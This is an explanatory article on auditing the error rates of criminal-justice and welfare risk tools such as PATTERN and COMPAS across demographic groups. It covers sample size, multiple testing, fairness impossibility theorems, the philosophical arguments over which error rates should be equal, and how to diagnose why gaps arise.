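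The National Institute of Justice calls these differences its leading concern about the tool. The Justice Department had already moved the cut-points between risk levels, which changes who gets flagged but not what a score means. Training the tool on reconviction instead of rearrest might also help. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the data for this. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether it would work.

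The law calls for a review of PATTERN every year, but the August 2024 review was still the latest when GAO reported, and it was the newest listed by the Federal Bureau of Prisons. The next review was due to cover people released in the year starting in October 2019. They would include the first people scored with PATTERN while in prison, but the pandemic may have changed both early releases and policing, which would make their results harder to interpret.

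### How many cases a rate needs

The 41 percent for Black men comes from 7,373 men who didn't recidivate. For Native American men it comes from 392, of whom PATTERN flagged 160. These are everyone who met the study's criteria, not a sample in the usual sense. But the bureau will use the tool on people released in later years, and another year's 392 men would give a somewhat different rate. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much difference to expect from chance:

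p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the observed FPR and *n* is the number of people without the outcome. For Native American men, *p* is 160/392, or 0.408, and the square root is 0.0248. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.049, so the interval is about 36 to 46 percent. For Black men it is narrower, from 39.5 to 41.7 percent.

The same formula, turned around, gives the number of people without the outcome that an auditor needs for a chosen margin of error:

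| Margin of error | FPR near 20% | FPR near 40% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 93 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 369 |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | 2,305 |

A large group can include few people who don't recidivate. With a base rate of 72 percent, it takes more than 1,300 Native American men to find 369 who don't. Comparing two groups takes even more people because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between FPRs of 20 and 25 percent, an auditor needs about 1,100 people without the outcome in each group. The COMPAS gap in FPR is far larger, with a 95 percent interval of 18 to 25 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For the small gap in PPV, the interval runs from roughly 0 to 8 points.

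For the FNR, *n* is the number of people who had the outcome, so it is small when the outcome is rare. Only 285 of the 5,157 women in the PATTERN review had a new violent arrest: 92 white, 87 Black, 77 Hispanic, 28 Native American and 1 Asian. A large difference between groups can still be detected with numbers this small. Among the women with a new violent arrest, PATTERN missed 87 percent of the white women and 56 percent of the Black women. The interval for that difference is wide, from 18 to 43 points, but it excludes zero.

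Nothing similar is possible for the 96 Asian women, because only one was arrested for violence. PATTERN had not flagged her, so the table gives an FNR of 1.00. With one arrest, the rate could only have been 0 or 1. The formula above fails here, giving a margin of error of zero. An exact method, which works directly from the probabilities of small counts, gives an interval from 2.5 to 100 percent.

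The AUC for the same women is also unreliable, because only one of the 96 was arrested. It is the share of the other 95 who scored lower than she did, counting ties as half. Its rise from 0.52 at their first assessment in prison to 0.72 at their last is therefore not good evidence that the tool's predictions improved. The review gives an interval of 0.62 to 0.81 for the later figure, which is much too narrow, since a different woman's arrest could have produced almost any value.

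The National Institute of Justice warns readers about these results and marks every group in which any of the four cells has fewer than 30 people. The marked groups include Asian women, whose PPV of 91 percent on the general scale is based on the 11 women PATTERN flagged, 10 of whom recidivated.

### Testing many groups at once

Even with enough people in each group, an auditor who makes many comparisons will find some gaps due to chance. By a common rule, a gap is significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real difference. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a tool with no real gaps, the chance that at least one test shows a significant gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

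The PATTERN review compares four groups with white people on each of four scales, for a total of 16 comparisons. Ten have p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below about 0.003, and eight of the ten pass. The two that fail are small underpredictions of violence, for Hispanic men (p = 0.019) and Black women (p = 0.039). All the large gaps on the general scales remain significant, except the one for Asian women, which wasn't significant before the correction.

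Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, but it can miss real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th of the 16 with 0.05 × *k*/16. The result for Hispanic men ranks ninth and passes, since 0.019 is below 0.028. The result for Black women ranks tenth and fails, since 0.039 is above 0.031. The choice of method depends on whether a false alarm or a missed gap would do more harm.

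Corrections for multiple testing only work if the auditor counts every test. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, warns against testing only the subgroups that stand out after looking through the results. The number of comparisons grows quickly. Five racial groups, two sexes and PATTERN's six age bands make 60 subgroups and 1,770 possible pairs. With no real gaps, about 88 of those pairs would still have p-values below 0.05. Correcting for so many tests can hide real gaps, so it makes sense to choose a short list of comparisons in advance.

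*KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, specifies its main measure in advance: the largest gap in error rates between groups. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, a computer randomly reassigns the group labels among people with the same outcome 5,000 times and recalculates the gap each time. If few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The procedure then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. It reports groups below a minimum size as too small to test.

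### Groups inside groups

Testing race and sex separately isn't enough, because a tool can look fair on both and still treat a combination of them badly. Suppose each of the four inner cells in this invented table has the same number of people without the outcome:

| FPR | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Group B | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Both groups | 20% | 20% | 20% |

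An auditor who compared only A with B, and men with women, would find no gap at all.

PATTERN's figures show a less extreme version. With men and women combined, the FPR on the general scales is 38 percent for Black people and 18 percent for white people. That 20-point gap comes almost entirely from men. The rates are 13 percent for Black women and 11 percent for white women. But comparing FPRs alone would miss that the tool again overpredicts recidivism for Black women relative to white women. It flagged about a fifth of each group, though 27 percent of the Black women recidivated and 34 percent of the white women did.

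Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed checking many such combinations and multiplying each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so that tiny groups with unreliable figures don't dominate. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object that someone must still choose a cutoff, and that the weighting can leave small groups unprotected. A 30-point gap for 1 percent of the population counts the same as a 0.6-point gap for half of it.

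Their alternative sets the cutoff according to the amount of evidence. When all four counts in a comparison are at least 30, they use an ordinary confidence interval for the gap. For smaller groups they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely and updates on the data. They then draw many plausible values of the gap, and if the middle 95 percent exclude zero, they count the group as treated differently. This method always gives an answer, but with very few cases the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Applied to the single missed arrest among the Asian women, the same approach gives an FNR between 16 and 99 percent, a range narrower than the exact interval only because of that assumption.

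Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small to test. They work with the share of people who get an unfavorable decision, but similar limits apply to error rates. If half the population gets an unfavorable decision, the difference for a group of 10 is significant only if at least 9 members get one. If 90 percent of the population does, the test cannot show that a group smaller than 35 fares worse, even if every member gets an unfavorable decision.

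*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this idea by counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. In a simple version, the COMPAS gap of 21 points, with a margin of error of 3, would count as 18. A gap of 10 points with a margin of 12 would count as zero. This keeps developers from adjusting a model to fit noise. But an auditor who sees a zero can't tell whether the groups have equal error rates or there is too little data to detect a difference.

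### When a gap is small enough to accept

Some audits treat a failure to detect a gap as evidence that there is none. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data can't rule out a gap of zero. The less data there is, the easier this certificate is to get. *KAISEN* takes the more careful position that a result from too few people is not evidence of equal treatment.

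Tang and colleagues' method also identifies groups that differ from the average. In the COMPAS data, it showed that Black men under 25 were flagged unusually often and white women unusually rarely. These differences are in how often people are flagged, not how often the flag is wrong, so an auditor would still need the error table for each group.

With enough data, even trivial gaps can become statistically significant. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on recidivism data from the National Institute of Justice, dividing the records into 250 parts and testing each model on one part at a time. One model's accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower for Black people than for white people, and the difference was highly statistically significant. The test probably overstates the evidence, because it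 treats the 250 results as independent although the models behind them shared nearly all their training data. Even if the gap is real, it may be too small to matter when deciding whether to use the tool.

A better approach is to decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, and to call two groups' rates similar only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. Suppose the limit for PATTERN's general scale is 5 percentage points either way. The FPR for Black women is 2 points higher than for white women, with an interval from 1 point lower to 4.7 points higher, so the rates count as similar. For Native American women, the observed gap is less than half a point, but because only 112 of them didn't recidivate, the interval runs from 6 points lower to 5.5 points higher, and the auditor can't call the rates similar.

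## Choosing among fairness criteria that cannot all be met

An auditor who sets a limit on acceptable gaps also has to decide which gaps it applies to, since closing one gap often opens another. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven statistical criteria that researchers have proposed as requirements of fairness. Most of the argument about risk screening concerns the four below. TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in one group of N people.

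| Criterion | What must be the same in every group | The complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flagging rates | (TP + FP) / N | The tool picks out people like me more often. |
| Equal PPV | TP / (TP + FP) | When the tool flags people like me, it is wrong more often. |
| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1, given S = s), the share with the outcome at each score s | My score overstates the risk of people like me. |
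| Equalized odds | FP / (FP + TN) and FN / (FN + TP) | Of the people who did nothing wrong, the tool flags more in my group. |

Strict calibration also requires the score to equal the observed rate. Equalized odds requires, in part, that false negative rates (FNRs) be equal across groups. If they differ, a crime victim might ask why the tool misses a larger share of offenders from one group than from another.

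### The equation behind the conflict

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with an equation that follows from the four cells of the error table for a group of N people with base rate *p*.

- The number of people with the outcome is pN. The tool flags all of them except the false negatives, so TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
- Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), rearranging gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
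- The number of people without the outcome is (1 − p)N, so FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N).

Putting the first two lines into the third cancels N and leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 30 percent in two groups, with base rates of 30 and 50 percent. In the first group the FPR is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20 percent. In the second it is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 46.7 percent. No adjustment to the model can change this while the other figures stay where they are. The agency can only choose which figures to match:

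| | Flagged | PPV | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (base rate 30%) | 35% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Second group (base rate 50%), same PPV and FNR | 58% | 60% | 47% | 30% |
| Second group, same FPR and FNR | 45% | 78% | 20% | 30% |
| Second group, same flagging rate and PPV | 35% | 60% | 28% | 58% |

The agency could also match the PPV and the FPR across groups, but the tool would then miss 70 percent of the people with the outcome in the second group. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found a similar limit for calibrated scores in *On Fairness and Calibration*. Calibrated scores can have one error rate equalized across groups, but only by methods that do no better than making some of the predictions at random.

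The equation applies to any way of sorting people, including a judge's hunches. It accounts for the gap in false positive rates in Broward County, where COMPAS had similar positive predictive values for Black and white defendants but Black defendants had a higher base rate. It doesn't show that the gap had to be as large as it was, because the gap also depends on the false negative rates.

Calibration does not guarantee equal PPV, although Chouldechova's 2016 text treats equal PPV as a consequence of it. Suppose a calibrated tool flags people with scores of 60 and 90 percent. If the flagged people in one group split evenly between the two scores, their PPV is 75 percent. If nine in ten of those in another group have the lower score, their PPV is 63 percent. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, found a gap like this in US credit scores. With the most accurate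 cutoff, 91 percent of the white applicants predicted to repay did so, compared with 79 percent of the Black applicants predicted to repay. They could equalize these figures, along with the default rates among people predicted to default, while losing about 1.4 points of accuracy. But the rule had to use each applicant's race and decide some white applicants' cases partly at random.

### The same conflict in scores

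A calibrated score doesn't guarantee equal PPVs, so a separate theorem is needed for scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved one in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It concerns three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't have it. The last two conditions are versions of equal FNRs and equal FPRs that don't depend on a threshold.

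The proof needs little more than an average. If a score is calibrated, 100 people scored at 30 percent include 30 with the outcome, and the same holds at every other score. A group's average score therefore equals its base rate *p*. Call the average score *x* among people without the outcome and *y* among people with it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Suppose each group's average risk score equals its base rate, and people with the outcome have an average score of 60 percent in both groups. People without the outcome must then average about 17 percent in a group with a 30 percent base rate and 40 percent in a group with a 50 percent base rate. Groups with different base rates can match on both averages only if everyone with the outcome scores 100 percent and everyone without it scores 0.

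All three conditions can be met together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. No court or welfare office predicts perfectly. With equal base rates, a tool can meet all three, for instance by giving everyone the same score, but an ordinary tool can still fail them.

Accepting small gaps between groups offers limited help, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool that nearly satisfies all three conditions must be close to one of the exceptions. If an agency with base rates of 30 and 50 percent tolerates a 5-point gap between groups in each average score, the equation above requires that the first group's scores average at least 82.5 percent for people with the outcome and at most 7.5 percent for people without it. By comparison, if the first group's flag in the earlier table is treated as a calibrated score of 60 percent for flagged people and 14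 percent for the rest, those averages are 46 and 23 percent.

### Longer checklists and possible ways out

Checking more criteria does not solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that passing a finite checklist never certifies that a tool is fair. The paper represents the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion measures the arrow along one direction. If the groups differ but every criterion on the list measures zero, the arrow must point in a direction that nobody measured, and the tool would fail a criterion for that direction.

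The theorem assumes two groups, a yes-or-no outcome, and criteria that compare group averages or can be built from such comparisons. It holds even when the groups have equal base rates. But under the theorem, any difference in the data counts as possible unfairness, even one that nobody has reason to object to. An agency that cares about four particular criteria can still check those four.

A more practical result in the same paper is a minimum price for a useful tool:

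gap in flagging rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (1 − FNR − FPR)

The last factor measures how much better the tool is than picking people at random. With base rates 20 points apart, an FNR of 30 percent and an FPR of 20 percent, the two gaps must total at least 10 points. The equal-error-rate row in the earlier table is exactly at this minimum, since the tool flags 35 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other.

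Other researchers weaken one of the conditions. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a looser form of calibration, called Spanning, that is consistent with equalized odds. An agency can also keep the score calibrated and equalize error rates only in the decisions it bases on the score, usually by applying different decision rules to different groups.

All of these results treat the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, such as reporting income honestly. Complying has a cost *c*, and a favorable decision, such as avoiding an audit, is worth an amount *r*, the stakes. A person complies if

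r × (chance of a favorable decision after complying − chance after not complying) ≥ c

The agency first equalizes the error rates, partly by randomizing decisions. It then changes the stakes for each group until both groups comply at the same rate. Because the groups then have equal base rates and equal error rates, their positive predictive values (PPVs) are also equal.

In one example, compliance costs average 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Suppose complying raises the chance of a favorable decision by 50 percentage points. Stakes of 2 lead 84 percent of the first group to comply, but the second group needs stakes of 4 to reach the same rate. If the stakes are fines, the group that already finds it harder to comply faces a fine twice as large for the same decision. Many people would find that worse than the error gap the larger fine removes.

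Penn and Patty don't recommend the scheme, and they show that equal stakes are sometimes enough, depending on how costs are spread within each group. Their model also requires that people know the rule and still have a choice to make. The model could apply to tax or benefit reporting but, as they point out, not to criminal history or anything else that has already happened.

### Equal burdens on people who did nothing wrong

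This mathematics does not determine which gap an agency should accept. The case for equalized odds begins with people who would have stayed out of trouble. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if such people get higher scores in one group than in another, they have done nothing to warrant the higher scores.

Chouldechova measured this burden as the difference between two groups' average penalties among people who don't reoffend. It equals the extra penalty for a flag multiplied by the difference in FPRs. If a flag means 30 days in jail and no flag means none, FPRs of 20 and 46.7 percent mean that people who don't reoffend spend an average of 6 days in jail in one group and 14 in the other. Anyone defending the tool in public would have to explain that 8-day difference.

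Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that the false positive rate doesn't measure any individual's risk of unfair treatment. His example is a teacher grading papers that deserve either an A or a B. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher's B grades are correct 80 percent of the time in both sections.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
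|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| FPR | 10% | 40% |

A student in Section 2 who deserved an A but got a B complains that he was four times as likely to get this error as a student in Section 1. Long replies that the student has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because a B there has the same 20 percent chance of being wrong. Long argues that if being in the other group wouldn't have been better for the student, he can't complain that the procedure was unfair to his group.

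If the teacher's mistakes depended only on what a paper deserved, A papers would get Bs equally often in both sections. In the example they get Bs more often in Section 2, so either the A papers there look weaker or the teacher is letting the section influence the grade. In the first case, moving the same paper to Section 1 would change nothing, and Long is right. In the second, the student has good reason to want to move. We can't tell from the FPRs which case we are in, so a gap between them is a good reason to investigate the tool before declaring it unfair.

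Long also objects to the remedy. With a calibrated score and unequal base rates, equalizing FPRs means setting a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate, or a lower one for the other group. Officials would then release one defendant and detain another with the same estimated risk. An agency can even equalize FPRs by raising the first group's rate from 20 to 46.7 percent, which would harm another 187 people without the outcome in a group of 1,000 by flagging them, and help nobody in the second group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative from non-comparative complaints. Those 187 people would have a non-comparative complaint, because a needless flag harms them regardless of how the tool treats anyone else.

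### Coins in two rooms

Hedden's argument is more general than Long's and holds even when base rates are equal. In Hedden's example, each person gets a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and then goes to one of two rooms. The tool uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 percent. The coins land heads at the labeled rates.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
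| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |

The tool fails ten of the eleven criteria on Hedden's list, all except calibration. Yet no tool could predict better, and this one ignores which room a person is in. Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the ten, though failing one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

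Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that a coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin many times. A defendant's score is based on what other people did, because no court can release the same defendant a thousand times. Viganò and colleagues hold that people have a right to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh it. Predictions based on other people's records may violate that right, so they may be fair only if they meet extra conditions on who bears the harm of mistakes. Equal error rates could be one of those conditions, even if predictions about coins can be fair without them.

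A second version of the coin example in Hedden's paper partly answers this objection. In this version, the people scored by any calibrated tool that predicts reoffending are sorted into two rooms. Error rates could differ between the rooms without the tool being unfair to anyone because of the room they are in. Since these predictions are based on other people's records, the result can't depend entirely on the difference between coins and people.

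But Hedden sorts people into the rooms at random, and random sorting rarely produces large gaps between large groups. A lasting gap between thousands of Black and white defendants needs another explanation. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room number, affects how people behave and which facts a tool has about them. He would locate any resulting injustice in society or in the decision, not in the prediction. That distinction helps in deciding what to fix, but it matters less to an official deciding whether to detain people based on their scores, because the scores lead to the same detentions wherever the injustice lies.

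### Equal meaning for scores and flags

The argument for calibration is that people who act on a score need it to mean the same risk in every group. If a score of 8 means an 80 percent risk for white defendants and a 60 percent risk for Black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with an 8 is in effect using a lower risk threshold for Black defendants. Long considers this plainly unfair because the judge gives less weight to needless detention when the defendant is Black.

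Long's argument depends on the threshold being right. If needlessly detaining someone does harm *a* and releasing someone who reoffends does harm *b*, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is a/(a + b). If needless detention is three times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, the threshold is 75 percent. Long accepts that different thresholds could be justified if detention does more harm in one group than in another, for example because more of its members would lose their jobs. If needless detention were four times as bad in that group, its threshold would be 80 percent. He bases that adjustment on the harm, regardless of which group has the higher base rate.

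A crude tool can easily be calibrated too. Giving every resident of a neighborhood the neighborhood's average risk produces a calibrated score, even though the most careful resident gets the same score as the most reckless. Long agrees that calibration isn't enough and that people can object if a more accurate tool was available.

Sometimes a tool can be calibrated only if it uses group membership. Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each with an unlabeled coin. The coins land heads 10 percent of the time in one room and 30 percent in the other. A tool that didn't use the room could not give everyone the right score. He would rather let the tool use the room than give up calibration. PATTERN's designers made a similar choice when they built separate models for women and men.

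Requiring equal PPV addresses the concern that more of one group's searches are wasted. If investigators find a mistake in 60 percent of the flagged claims from one group and 78 percent from another, they are investigating the first group on weaker grounds. But PPV is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. In the coin example, both rooms use the same rule, yet the PPVs are 75 percent in room A and 60 percent in room B because the people flagged in room A are much clearer cases. Raising room B's PPV would require a stricter rule there.

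### Equal shares of scrutiny

An auditor can check whether a tool flags groups at equal rates without knowing any outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026), from the Dutch justice ministry's research center, reports that this makes the criterion popular in the Netherlands. An investigation of checks on student grants used it, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires it when officials use profiling to preselect people for closer investigation. Equal flagging rates also won't reproduce distortions in the records, such as when police arrest one group more heavily than its behavior warrants.

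The usual objection to requiring equal flagging rates is that a perfect tool would fail the requirement whenever base rates really differ. Bargh and colleagues show that an imperfect tool with the same error rates in both groups would also fail, unless it does no better than chance. A group's flagging rate is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate, FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If only p differs between the groups, their flagging rates match only when FPR = 1 − FNR.

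Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers who apply would repay on time, but only a tenth of the young workers would. If the bank preselects 30 percent of each group and passes over 30 percent of the applicants in each who would repay on time, it preselects 10 percent of the experienced workers who wouldn't and 26 percent of the young workers who wouldn't.

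Bargh and colleagues advise agencies to compare base rates before relying on equal flagging rates. But this criterion is most useful when outcomes are unknown, and without outcomes an agency does not know the base rates. It would first have to estimate them by checking a random sample from each group. Until it does, unequal flagging rates are a reason to investigate, and equal rates are weak evidence that the tool is fair.

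### Changing the decision

Chouldechova measures burden by multiplying the gap in false positive rates between groups by the extra penalty a flagged person receives. The impossibility theorems limit what an agency can do about the false positive rates, but the agency can still change the penalty. If a court replaced 30 days in jail with a phone call before the hearing, a false positive rate of 46.7 percent would do little harm in either group.

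In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green argues that the conflict among fairness criteria looks inescapable because researchers study a single decision procedure in isolation. He proposes that they start with the injustice a policy is meant to reduce, then ask which decisions, if any, an algorithm could improve. On this view, what officials do with a high score matters more than which error rates they equalize.

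Hedden reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with congestion charges. A city worried about the cost to poorer drivers could keep the charge simple and cut their taxes, which may work better than complicated exemptions. Long thinks the fairest course is probably to abolish most pretrial detention.

The argument for changing the response to a risk score has limits. The staff who buy a tool can rarely rewrite bail law, and a promise of later reform doesn't help someone in jail now. A softer response can also do harm if it leaves victims unprotected. But an agency with some freedom over its response should choose it before debating fairness metrics, because the response determines which errors do harm.

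### Punishment, help and the number of places

When a flag brings a penalty, a gap in false positive rates means that people in one group are wrongly penalized more often. When a flag brings help, the false negative rate is more relevant because the people harmed are those who needed help and didn't get it. Some tools are already used to direct help. Chouldechova mentions one that US federal courts use after conviction, meant to guide efforts to reduce risk.

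Equalizing the wrong error rate can hurt the group it was supposed to protect. Long imagines a program that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalizing false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so a Black defendant could be denied money that a white defendant with the same risk would receive.

Scarcity makes this conflict worse. Suppose a program has 500 places for two groups of 1,000 people each, with 300 people in need in the first group and 500 in the second. For simplicity, assume that 60 percent of the places go to people in need, however the agency divides the places between the groups.

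| What the agency equalizes | Places for the first and second group | Share of people in need who get a place |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 292 and 208 | 58% and 25% |
| Flagging rate | 250 and 250 | 50% and 30% |
| FNR | 188 and 312 | 38% and 38% |

All three rules reach 300 people in need, but equalizing false positive rates gives fewer places to the group with more need. With equal false negative rates, a person in need has the same chance of getting a place in either group.

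Now suppose that the 500 places are fraud investigations and that "need" means a false claim. The first row, which was the worst for distributing help, now burdens honest claimants equally, with 17 percent of them investigated in each group. In practice the 60 percent wouldn't stay constant, because investigators who took more cases from one group would have to take weaker ones. The agency would then have to decide how many missed false claims it would accept to keep the burden equal.

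Long suspects that equal FPRs appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. If 150 people are known to be suitable for a trip with only 120 places, everyone should have the same 20 percent chance of missing out. But in risk screening nobody knows in advance who the suitable people are, so he thinks the comparison fails. It still has some force for the investigations. An honest claimant knows that her claim is correct, even if the agency doesn't, and she can reasonably ask why her chance of being investigated should depend on the mistakes of people who resemble her.

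An agency that offers help and has plenty of places can lower its threshold to reach more people in both groups. The extra false positives cost money but don't take a place from anyone. If an agency instead uses spare capacity to punish more people, each additional false positive harms someone.

A child protection investigation can lead to help or punishment. After the same score and the same kind of visit, one family may get a childcare place and another may lose a child. If the agency used one threshold for offering services and another for opening an investigation, it could compare false negative rates between groups for the first and false positive rates for the second.

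## Finding out why the error rates differ

Two tools can have the same gap in error rates for different reasons, so a remedy that works for one may do nothing for the other. If a tool wrongly flags too many people in a small group because its developers had few cases from that group, collecting more cases should help. But if the errors occur because the records leave out something that matters only for that group, collecting more of the same records won't help.

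Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's average error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the recorded facts. Two people with identical records can behave differently, and no formula gets both right. Bias has a narrower meaning here than in public debate. It is the error from a formula that can't follow the real pattern however many cases it is fitted to, like a straight line drawn through a curve. Variance is the error due to chance in which cases the developers happened to have. (For yes-or-no predictions the full formula adds weights, because an unstable model sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.)

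The gap in error rates between two groups is then the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Collecting more cases of the same kind reduces only the variance. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, and reducing noise requires new kinds of information about people. This analysis assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, so it doesn't cover distorted labels.

### One model for two groups

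Suppose an agency has records on 10,000 people, and its tool uses a single fact, whether a person has had past contact with the agency.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| With a past contact | 1,800 (20%) | 500 (50%) | 2,300 |
| With a contact and the outcome | 720 (40% of contacts) | 100 (20%) | 820 (35.7%) |
| Without a contact | 7,200 | 500 | 7,700 |
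| Without a contact, with the outcome | 720 (10% of the rest) | 75 (15%) | 795 (10.3%) |
| Base rate | 16% | 17.5% | 16.2% |

A model fitted to everyone assigns a risk of 35.7 percent (820/2,300) to people with a contact and 10.3 percent to everyone else. Those scores are close to the true rates in group A but far from those in group B, because most of the cases come from group A. The agency then flags everyone with a contact.

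| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, without the outcome | 1,080 | 400 |
| All people without the outcome | 7,560 | 825 |
| FPR | 14.3% | 48.5% |
| FNR | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |

The false positive rate is more than three times as high in group B, although the base rates are nearly equal. Contact is more common in group B and is also a weaker sign of the outcome there. To separate these two effects, an auditor can calculate what group A's false positive rate would be if half of its members had a contact, as in group B. Of every 1,000 people, 300 would have a contact but not the outcome, and 450 would have neither, so the rate would be 300/750, or 40 percent. By this calculation, 25.7 points of the 34.2-point gap come from how common contact is, and 8.5 from its weaker link with the outcome. If the auditor instead gives group B the contact rate of group A, the split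 is 29.4 and 4.8 points.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) recommend a general version of this check in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. The auditor weights people so that the groups have the same mix of recorded facts, then compares the error rates again. If the tool doesn't use group membership, any remaining gap is evidence that the same facts go with different risks in different groups. The check also reveals a problem that the raw false negative rates hide. Group B's rate is slightly lower than group A's, but if group A had group B's mix of contacts, its rate would be only 20 percent.

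A gap that disappears after weighting is weaker evidence because, as Pfohl and colleagues warn, the weighting can't tell a good model from a bad one. If people with the same facts have the same risk in both groups, the gap will disappear even for a useless model, as long as the model ignores group membership. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same distinction to build a formal test for subgroups in which a tool becomes less accurate on new data, such as data from another county or a later year.

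Chen and colleagues' three parts can be calculated for this example. A score's error is usually measured as the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over a group. At a true risk of *p*, the noise is p(1 − p) and the bias is the squared difference between the score and *p*.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.024 |
| Bias | less than 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
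| Variance | less than 0.0001 | less than 0.0001 | almost none |
| Total | 0.120 | 0.157 | 0.037 |

About two thirds of the gap is noise and one third is bias. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would again give scores of 35.7 and 10.3 percent. Increasing group B to 9,000 people would change the score for a contact to 25.7 percent, which is too low for group A and still too high for group B.

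Letting the weight on contact differ by group removes the bias. The scores become 40 and 10 percent in group A, and 20 and 15 percent in group B. But with a threshold of 18 percent, the tool flags the same people as before, so the false positive rates don't change. With a threshold of 25 percent, it flags nobody in group B and misses all 175 people there who have the outcome. Contact accounts for 11 percent of the variation in outcomes in group A but less than half of 1 percent in group B, so the agency needs some other fact to distinguish the 175 people in group B who have the outcome from the 825 who don't.

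### Different spreads of risk around one threshold

As in Hedden's coin example, error rates can differ even when every score is right. Suppose a tool with a 50 percent threshold gives each person in two new groups one of three scores, and each score matches the observed outcome rate in both groups.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People scored at 10% | 500 | 300 |
| People scored at 30% | 300 | 300 |
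| People scored at 60% | 200 | 400 |
| Base rate | 26% | 36% |
| FPR | 10.8% | 25% |
| FNR | 53.8% | 33.3% |

The agency treats people with the same risk alike, but Group D has the higher FPR because twice as many of its members are above the threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses the economists' term "infra-marginality" for this. Whether two groups face the same standard depends on the people near the threshold, but an error rate also averages over people far from it.

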